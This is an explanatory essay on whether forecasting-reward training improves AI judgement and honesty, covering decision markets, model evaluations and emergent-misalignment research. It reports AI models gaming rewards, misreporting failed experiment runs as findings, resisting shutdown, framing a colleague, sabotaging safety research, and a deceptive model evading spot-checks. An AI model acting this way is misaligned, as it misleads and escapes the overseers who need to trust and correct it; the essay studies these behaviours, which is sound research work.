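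Suppose a patient with an injured knee can have an operation or do physiotherapy. The operation has a 70% chance of curing the knee, a 25% chance of changing nothing and a 5% chance of making it worse. Physiotherapy has a 50% chance of curing it and otherwise changes nothing. The patient counts a cure as 100 points, no change as 0 and a worse knee as −200. On average, the operation is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 60 points and physiotherapy is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the patient should have the operation.

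Better forecasting can change this decision. Suppose a well-informed forecaster knows that the operation cures 70% of such knees and makes 12% worse. The operation is then worth only 46 points, and physiotherapy is the better choice. Supporters of forecasting training are right that many bad decisions come from forecasting errors of this kind.

The −200 for a worse knee depends on what the patient values, so it can't come from the forecast. A worse knee could end a dancer's career, so a dancer might rate it −500. The operation would then be worth 45 points, even with the original 5% risk, and the dancer should choose physiotherapy. Physiotherapy is the better choice for anyone who rates a worse knee below −400, so two patients who agree on every probability can still be right to choose differently.

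### Why a conditional forecast isn't a forecast of an effect

The formula requires the probability of each result if the person takes the option. Most forecasts about choices instead give the probability of the result given that somebody took the option. The two can differ widely because people's reasons for choosing an option may also be related to the result.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 80 are healthy and 20 are failing. Boards dismiss the chief executive at 10 of the failing firms and at none of the healthy ones. The table gives the chance that each kind of firm survives for five years.

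| Kind of firm | Survival if the board dismisses the chief executive | Survival if the board keeps the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy (80 firms) | 95% | 95% |
| Failing (20 firms) | 40% | 30% |

In this example, dismissing the chief executive helps failing firms and doesn't hurt healthy ones. But all 10 firms that dismiss theirs are failing, so only 40% of them survive. Of the 90 firms that don't, 80 are healthy, and about 88% of the 90 survive. A forecaster who can't tell which firms are failing should give a firm a 40% chance of survival if it dismisses its chief executive and an 88% chance if it doesn't. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a director who read them as the effects of the two choices would keep a chief executive even when dismissal would help the firm.

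If every board dismissed its chief executive, 84% of the firms would survive, compared with 82% if none did. For the firms that actually dismissed theirs, a forecast of 84% would have an expected Brier score 0.19 worse than a forecast of 40%, the survival rate among those firms. Rewarding forecast accuracy would therefore train a model away from the figure needed to calculate the effect of dismissal.

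More information can solve the problem. A forecaster who knew that a particular firm was failing would put its chance of survival at 40% with dismissal and 30% without, and the board could use both numbers to decide. But the forecaster needs to know everything that influenced both the board's choice and the firm's survival, and boards see accounts that nobody outside the firm has read.

Statisticians write P(A|B) for the chance of A given that B happens, and P(A|do(B)) for the chance of A if someone makes B happen. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight about using betting markets to make decisions, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest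 that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. A life insurer can use the difference in death rates to set prices, but someone deciding whether to buy vitamin pills needs to know the effect of taking them.

### The dispute over decision markets

People who study prediction markets have argued about this problem for years. A decision market could, for example, help a firm's board decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. Traders bet on the firm's future share price in two markets, one for each option. The board chooses the option with the higher price, and the organiser refunds all bets in the other market. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the proposal to his 1999 article on decision markets. He calls it "futarchy" when a government uses it.

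Dynomight objects that the prices would estimate P(A|B), which isn't what the board needs. For example, traders might bet on the chance of nuclear war if an American president declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would allow for the danger of a clash with Russian aircraft, but also for the possibility that a president willing to declare one would do other dangerous things. The price would then overstate the danger of the no-fly zone itself. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, had already described how this kind of error could lead a society governed by such markets to the wrong decision.

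Dynomight shows with two coins that letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help, even though the decision then reveals nothing about anyone's mood. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. Traders can buy a contract on either coin that pays $1 if it lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

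Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, so its contract should cost more. But suppose traders will learn which side coin B lands on before trading ends. If it is heads, the price of B will rise, the organiser will flip it and its buyers will collect $1. If it is tails, the price will collapse and they will get their money back. Buyers of B can hardly lose, so its contract is worth almost $1. Bolton Bailey set up a real market with these rules, and people bid the price of B far above that of A. However, the prices were right by the time the market closed, because everyone had learned which side coin B lands on.

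Hanson accepts that the early prices were biased but considers the flaw minor. The bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. Organisers can prevent it by letting insiders trade, so that the price already includes what the decision-makers know, and by announcing the decision's timing just before it happens.

Dynomight had already described a harder case, in which nobody knows when trading will end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that traders learn the truth about coin B. The two events are equally likely to come first, so a fair price U for coin B satisfies

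½(0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59(1 − U) = 0,

which gives a price of about 74 cents. The first term covers an early close, when the organiser flips coin B because it has the higher price. The second covers the case where traders learn the truth first, and buyers either collect $1 or get a refund. Half the time, then, the organiser flips the worse coin. With a 59% coin and a 60% coin, this hardly matters. But the same formula gives a price of 62 cents for a trick coin with only a 45% chance of being heads, and the market would still choose it over coin A.

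Hanson's answer is to hold a separate market just before each moment when someone could decide, with "wait" as a third option. This would remove the bias from the coin example. A commenter on Dynomight's essay adds that the error mostly affects options about to be rejected. For example, a contract on amputating a cancer patient's leg might be overpriced because buyers expect a refund. But if the price rose high enough for doctors to go ahead, traders would have good reason to sell. That defence fails in the random-closing version, where an overpriced coin can win.

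Hanson's remedies are reasonable for someone designing a market, who can choose when the decision is made and who can trade. They help little in training a language model on past events, because the training questions are about choices that other people made for their own reasons, often using information that never appeared in the news. So Dynomight's criticism applies more strongly to forecasting training than to a well-run decision market.

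### Options that nobody takes

Dynomight also proves that no system of payouts can fix a market that cancels bets when the price is too low. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if the bet goes ahead, but disagree about what would happen if someone flipped the coin anyway after a cancellation. No payout can depend on a flip that never takes place, so every contract is worth the same to both traders, and their bets can't reveal who is right about the coin.

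Training on outcomes has the same gap. If a patient has the operation, the trainer learns how it went but not how physiotherapy would have gone. A model can estimate that from patients who chose physiotherapy, but only if they resemble this patient in every way that affects recovery, and they probably had milder injuries.

The gap also makes some bad advice permanent. Suppose a model tells 100 people that they have a 90% chance of regretting a move abroad, when the true figure is 30%. If they all believe it and stay, no outcome contradicts the forecast. If the model had said 10% and they had all gone, about 30 would have regretted it, and training on those outcomes would have corrected the mistake. Repeatedly retraining a model on the experiences of people who followed its advice would therefore correct excessive optimism much more reliably than excessive pessimism, and could produce an adviser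 that discourages people from good opportunities.

The known remedy is to choose at random some of the time. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision market can reward honest forecasts for every option if each option has some chance of being chosen and the organiser adjusts the scores for those chances. For example, if the decision-maker has a 5% chance of choosing an option, the organiser multiplies the forecaster's score for that option by 20 when it is chosen. Each option then counts equally on average (0.05 × 20 = 1), so forecasters gain nothing by making one look better or worse than they believe it is.

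Random choice also deals with hidden reasons for a decision. If a board dismissed its chief executive on the roll of a die, the dismissal would reveal nothing about the state of the firm. But the board would sometimes dismiss a good chief executive, and multiplying scores by 20 makes a forecaster's results depend more on luck. Random choice is easy for a shop comparing two website designs, but few people would accept it for a decision such as whether to marry.

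Doctors, companies and governments already run randomised trials, so trainers can get some of the benefit without asking anyone to gamble. Predicting whether patients on a new drug will live longer than those on a placebo means predicting the drug's effect, because chance decided who received it. Training on many such questions would reward a model for predicting what actions do. The questions would still cover few personal decisions, because nobody runs randomised trials on choices such as whether to marry. The average effect found in a trial also may not apply to a particular patient.

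### "If I do X, will I regret it?"

The developer who built the imitation internet trained some versions of the model partly on personal questions of the form "If I do X, will I regret it?" This is the most direct attempt so far to turn forecasting into advice. The person answers after living with the decision, so flattering them beforehand doesn't improve the model's score. Their answer also reflects some of their values. The dancer would regret a damaged knee more than most patients would, and a model that learned to predict this would have learned something about what matters to dancers.

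The developer reported results for these versions only on Metaculus questions, so there is no evidence yet that the personal questions improved the model's advice. These questions also have the same problem as the question about chief executives. People who leave a job often have another one lined up, so most of them may be glad they left. A model that learned this could give a very encouraging forecast to someone with no other offer, unless the person mentioned this unprompted or in reply to a question.

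Regret is also an incomplete measure of how well a decision turned out. Suppose someone could keep a safe job or start a business. The job has a 10% chance of leading to regret, worth −10 points, and a 90% chance of mild satisfaction, worth 20. The business has a 40% chance of leading to regret, worth −50, and a 60% chance of success, worth 100. The business has the higher expected value, 40 points compared with 17, but someone who wanted only to avoid regret would keep the job. A yes-or-no question about regret doesn't distinguish a mild disappointment from a disaster. People who turn down an opportunity also seldom find out what they missed, so they may not regret a serious mistake.

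These weaknesses are manageable while the model is rewarded only for accurate predictions, because its reward doesn't depend on whether people end up satisfied. The danger is greater if a developer uses the predictions to choose advice, or rewards a model for giving advice that people are later happy with, because satisfaction then becomes the target. The model could do well by recommending undemanding choices, lowering people's expectations, or persuading them afterwards that everything had worked out. It could also recommend choices that burden others, such as leaving a sister to care for a sick mother, because the person who made the choice may report no regrets.

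An adviser's forecasts can also influence whether people feel regret, just as a published forecast can cause a bank run. Someone who hears that they will probably regret a new job may start the job looking for signs that the forecast was right. Asking about specific results the person chose in advance, such as their income, health and friendships a year later, would make the score harder to influence this way. Someone would still have to decide how much each result matters.

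### How current models handle judgement

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as strong professionals on short-term questions. If forecasting ability and good judgement always went together, the latest models should also do well at work that depends on judgement.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the results by hand against that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to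 better work by people. They did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

An earlier round in October, which had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), shows more clearly what went wrong. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that required judgement.

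A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee, and those may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. But models are improving quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

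Choosing which research to do is a purer test of judgement, since it involves no software or graphic design. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

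Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 models did no better than would be expected from guessing. Even the 60% could be luck. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. The test also reuses the same 50 proposals in different pairs, which increases the role of luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and Baig and colleagues found a similar rise when the model scored the proposals one at a time. This suggests it had some real skill.

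Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' mistakes on TASTE look more like biases than gaps in knowledge. The AI model had written each proposal in response to a question, and the judges were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but the models often did. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions correctly, which implies that it judged only a quarter of the other 18 correctly. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. Reversing the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Training on a forecasting reward might reduce this inconsistency, because an answer that depends on the order of the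 evidence is usually a worse forecast.

Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences didn't reliably help. The models' explanations show that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. This could help a model predict the same researchers' choices without making it a better judge of research. A model trained on such preferences might learn the same shortcut.

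TASTE is also a prediction task, but models predict experts' opinions instead of events. Those opinions are an uncertain guide to which research would succeed. Before the experts talked to each other, they agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, avoided opinions by having models predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly at this too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of good research.

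AI can be excellent at forecasting and still do poorly on these tests, so a good forecasting score doesn't prove good judgement in general. This is much weaker evidence about whether forecasting training improves judgement, because the comparison wasn't a controlled test.

The top forecasting systems often combine several models with software that searches for news, while Epoch and TASTE tested individual general-purpose models that their developers hadn't trained specifically to forecast. The standards also differ, because a forecaster can match professionals while still making many errors, but a model has to meet every requirement to pass one of Epoch's tasks. And nobody knows whether these models would have done even worse on the same tasks if they had been worse at forecasting.

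A developer could make the comparison much fairer by testing one model on TASTE before and after forecasting training, but the test would have to be larger. If the two versions disagreed on 30% of the pairs, the developer would need about 940 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 percentage points.

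## Can training on one narrow reward change how a model behaves elsewhere?

Training can change a model's conduct as well as its skills. In experiments since 2025, researchers trained models to do one undesirable thing, and some of the models then gave dangerous advice, deceived users or expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to the training. Researchers call this spread of bad conduct emergent misalignment. Good conduct might spread too, so a model rewarded for accurate forecasts could become more honest in general, though it could also pick up unintended habits.

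### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate answers to 6,000 programming requests, where the answers contained code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that favoured enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

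Two control versions behaved normally. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same flawed code, but the users in its examples had asked for it for teaching purposes. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change. It also mattered that the programmer in the examples was putting users at risk without telling them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on bad advice in one area can make it misaligned in others. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. In all eight areas, the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong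 advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

They also got the effect with reinforcement learning, which is closer to forecasting training. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing, for answers that another model graded as inaccurate. A reward contains much less information than a written answer to imitate, but it still made the model broadly misaligned.

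### Learning to exploit a reward

Few developers would reward bad advice on purpose. Much more often, a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues tested whether learning to do this changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They trained models on over 1,000 examples of an assistant exploiting the grading rule on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. After this training, GPT-4.1 also fantasised about becoming a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down, though not every model was affected like this. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues reproduced the result and found that training on similar examples without the exploits didn't have this effect.

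In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the effect in realistic training. They told a model about some possible exploits, in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those exploits worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began cooperating with malicious users, reasoning about harmful goals and sabotaging safety research. These other behaviours did not appear when the researchers prevented the cheating. In one test, they asked the cheating model to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

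Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions would often fail. As the model learned to cheat nearly 100% of the time, its scores for deception, cooperation with misuse and other bad conduct rose. Training on a version of the tasks without the loopholes didn't have this effect. They ran the training five times, so a single unusual run doesn't explain the result.

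Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got weaker results with four other models. All four learned to cheat when their prompts described the exploits, but GPT-OSS-120b otherwise hardly changed. Even the most misaligned version of any model behaved badly in only about 6% of cases, averaged over several tests. Most of that came from a scenario in which a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules, which the model did 27% of the time.

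Another group trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of tasks, without telling them about any exploits. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes cheated on unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no other kinds of misconduct. Both did become broadly misaligned when the group trained them to imitate bad examples. The group suspects that the models had learned a collection of separate tricks rather than becoming cheaters in general. A commenter on this work says that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment by rewarding cheating failed and were never published, so broad misalignment may be less common than the published results suggest.

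Training on a narrow reward can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere in ways the usual tests miss. Wang and colleagues tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks, and another that a stricter grader had kept honest. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But the cheating version was more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

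### A change of character, or resemblance to the training data

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas, the characters a model learns to imitate while learning to predict text written by many kinds of people. Some of these characters are malicious. Training on bad advice rewards the model for acting like a malicious character, because doing so makes bad advice more likely. Such a character also lies and breaks the law, so the model picks up those habits too.

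They looked for such characters in GPT-4o's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into many separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the reasoning models trained on bad advice wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features in open-weight models. They traced the features to stories about villains and domination in web text.

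Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this account is too broad. They compared the original model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts with its activity on the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was to the training data by this measure, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. On average, this pattern did not appear when they simply told a model to be evil. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

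Li and colleagues also found that different kinds of bad training don't always produce the same internal change. After training on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the pattern associated with its own misalignment lowered this rate to 1.3%. Removing instead the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because training might strengthen a malicious character that appears more readily in some conversations than in others. But Li and colleagues' results are good evidence against a complete change of character. They also suggest that researchers should look for any effects of forecasting training first in conversations that resemble forecasting.

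Measurement problems make all these findings harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code could make a misaligned model behave well again. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery after 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can behave badly in very different ways.

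### The effect of framing

Which behaviours spread depends partly on what the training prompt says about the task. Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training prompt and removed it after training, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. The instruction already told the model to use Spanish, so training put less pressure on it to make Spanish a general habit.

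The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and harmless exploits, as measured after the instruction was removed. The model still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention flawed code did not reduce misalignment in this way. This helps explain why training on Betley and colleagues' teaching examples didn't cause misalignment, since the user's request gave an innocent reason for the flaws.

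A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly an instruction draws out bad behaviour during training, the better it tends to prevent that behaviour afterwards.

Jose and Stastny used the method with reinforcement learning. They told the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that exploiting them was acceptable. It cheated as much as before, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. They then tried to teach a model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described such cheating as useful to developers. This model spoke favourably of cheating, even in debates, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). So asking a model about its attitudes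 can be a poor way to predict how training will change its behaviour.

Framing is not a complete remedy. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it, though their models' misalignment rates were so low that a benefit would have been hard to detect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding by Riché and Warncke that a fixed training prompt can make good habits, as well as bad ones, depend on that prompt. Tan and colleagues found that telling a model protected by framing "You write insecure code" could bring back the broader misalignment.

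### What might spread from a forecasting reward

A forecasting reward favours the probabilities that a careful, candid analyst would give. If the persona account is right, training might strengthen that character, along with habits such as admitting doubt and correcting a user's mistakes. A 2024 study by Joshi and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, provides some indirect support. It found that training a model on one set of facts can make it more truthful about unrelated ones.

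But a shrewd bookmaker also needs accurate odds, and has no duty to be candid with customers. The score can't favour the analyst over the bookmaker if both give the same probabilities, but the wording of the prompt might. The Tübingen group told its model to maximise its score, while another developer could ask for an honest estimate to help someone make a decision. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with each prompt, and compare how they behave afterwards.

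Forecasting training also gives models chances to cheat, such as finding leaked answers or being wrong on purpose. Learning to do this might be harmless if the model treats it as ordinary research or play. It is more worrying if the prompt forbids using information from after the forecast date and the model learns that ignoring the instruction is rewarded. Training on events that haven't happened yet removes the leaks, much as Jose and Stastny's control tasks removed the loopholes. This is an advantage over programming tasks, where a model can often interfere with the tests.

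Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the kind of behaviour supporters most hope to change. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that training a 52-billion-parameter model to score highly with a reward model made it more likely to flatter users' work and to change its answers to fit their views, although a third kind of sycophancy showed no clear trend. A forecasting reward shouldn't make sycophancy worse.

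Whether training on prediction accuracy reduces existing sycophancy depends on the training questions. Suppose a founder whose business has a 30% chance of surviving tells the model that success is certain, and the model raises its forecast from 30% to 45% to please them. This worsens its expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225, so training would discourage it. But questions written from news articles don't include a user to please, so training on them gives the model no flattery to unlearn. Trainers could add users' hopes and opinions to the prompts, but they would have to include cases where the user's confidence is informative, because a founder may know a great deal about the business.

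No published study appears to have tested whether forecasting training changes sycophancy or honesty. The evidence on calibration is related, but a model can be well calibrated about trivia and still praise a bad business plan. Supporters predict that a model trained on forecasting will resist pressure from users and admit what it doesn't know, even when nobody asks for a probability. Sceptics predict that it will give more honest odds when someone asks for a forecast but flatter people as much as before in other conversations.

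Wang and colleagues' tests would be a good place to start. One test asks models about events after their training text ends and counts how often the models invent an answer. A model trained to forecast has practised giving uncertain answers to this kind of question, so it should do well. In another test, the model needs a tool it doesn't have, and can either admit this or make up a result. Doing better on that test would be much stronger evidence that honesty had spread beyond forecasting. The comparison should include a model trained on known facts, as in the missing experiment on judgement, with results for each kind of conduct reported separately.

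### Is a forecaster safer than an agent?

The developer who built the imitation internet thinks forecasting is a safer direction for AI than agents that act for themselves. A model rewarded only for accurate predictions has a simple, objective target. It can also be "read-only", meaning it can look things up but affects the world only through its final answer. In this view, a very good forecaster could help people solve most of their problems, though more slowly and with less danger than an agent would.

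*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why a simple target doesn't guarantee a simple system. Training selects a model for its answers, and very different internal processes can produce the same answers.

| What the model might be doing | On training questions | In other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model of the world to predict each outcome | Predicts accurately | Continues to predict |
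| Pursuing the best possible score over time | Predicts accurately | May give a bad forecast now to make later events easier to predict |
| Pursuing some other goal, and predicting well so that training won't change it | Predicts accurately | May mislead people when that serves its goal |

A system that pursues its score could have a motive to influence events, as in the bank-run example. Researchers call the last case in the table deceptive alignment. A low Brier score on past questions doesn't show which kind of system someone has.

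Hubinger and colleagues call prediction "the easiest inner alignment problem that we are aware of". Inner alignment means getting a system to pursue the goal it was trained on. A model that already understands the world needs little added complexity to aim at accurate prediction. Aiming to satisfy human preferences is much more complicated, so training might more easily produce a deceptive system with a simple goal of its own than one with that aim. Next-word prediction also scores each prediction separately and gives a model no direct reason to plan far ahead.

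However, their argument is mainly about next-word prediction, and they are less confident about models that go through reinforcement learning afterwards. A model that has learned to predict people must be able to represent people's plans, and reinforcement learning might turn that ability into planning for the model's own reward. Forecasting training is reinforcement learning, so their argument is only partly reassuring about it. The argument applies better to a forecaster that answers from fixed summaries than to one, like AlphaBet, that does its own research in many steps.

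These arguments are theoretical, and no published experiment appears to have found a forecasting model with a hidden goal. But they show why good forecasts alone can't establish that a model is safe.

A badly motivated forecaster can do less harm if it can only answer questions, as people often point out. The restriction rules out some of the worst conduct in the experiments on reward hacking, such as sending a blackmail email, and gives people time to think before they act. But it protects them much less if they do whatever the forecaster recommends, because a misleading answer can then cause the same harm as a bad action.

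People who choose actions by forecasts alone can choose badly even when the forecaster is honest. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the correct prediction is that the camera will still show the diamond. Forecasting questions are resolved using official figures and news reports, which can mislead in the same way. If a mayor asks which policy will lead to the lowest recorded crime, the accurate answer might be to discourage victims from going to the police.

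Checking the answers provides only partial protection. If people check a random 5% of forecasts, a model that misleads them once has a 95% chance of escaping notice. Hubinger and colleagues add that a deceptive model might recognise when a check is likely, and that one answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Some answers cannot be checked, including forecasts for options that nobody takes.

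The restriction is also easy to undo. A short program could ask a forecaster how likely each of 100 possible actions is to achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the forecaster would still only answer questions. The system's behaviour would depend on who chose the goal and what actions the program could take.

Developers also have a reason to loosen the restriction themselves. The safest forecaster would read only from a stored archive, with no connection to the outside world, but the developer of the imitation internet found that a version of the model with live tools did better in live forecasting than one limited to the archive tools.
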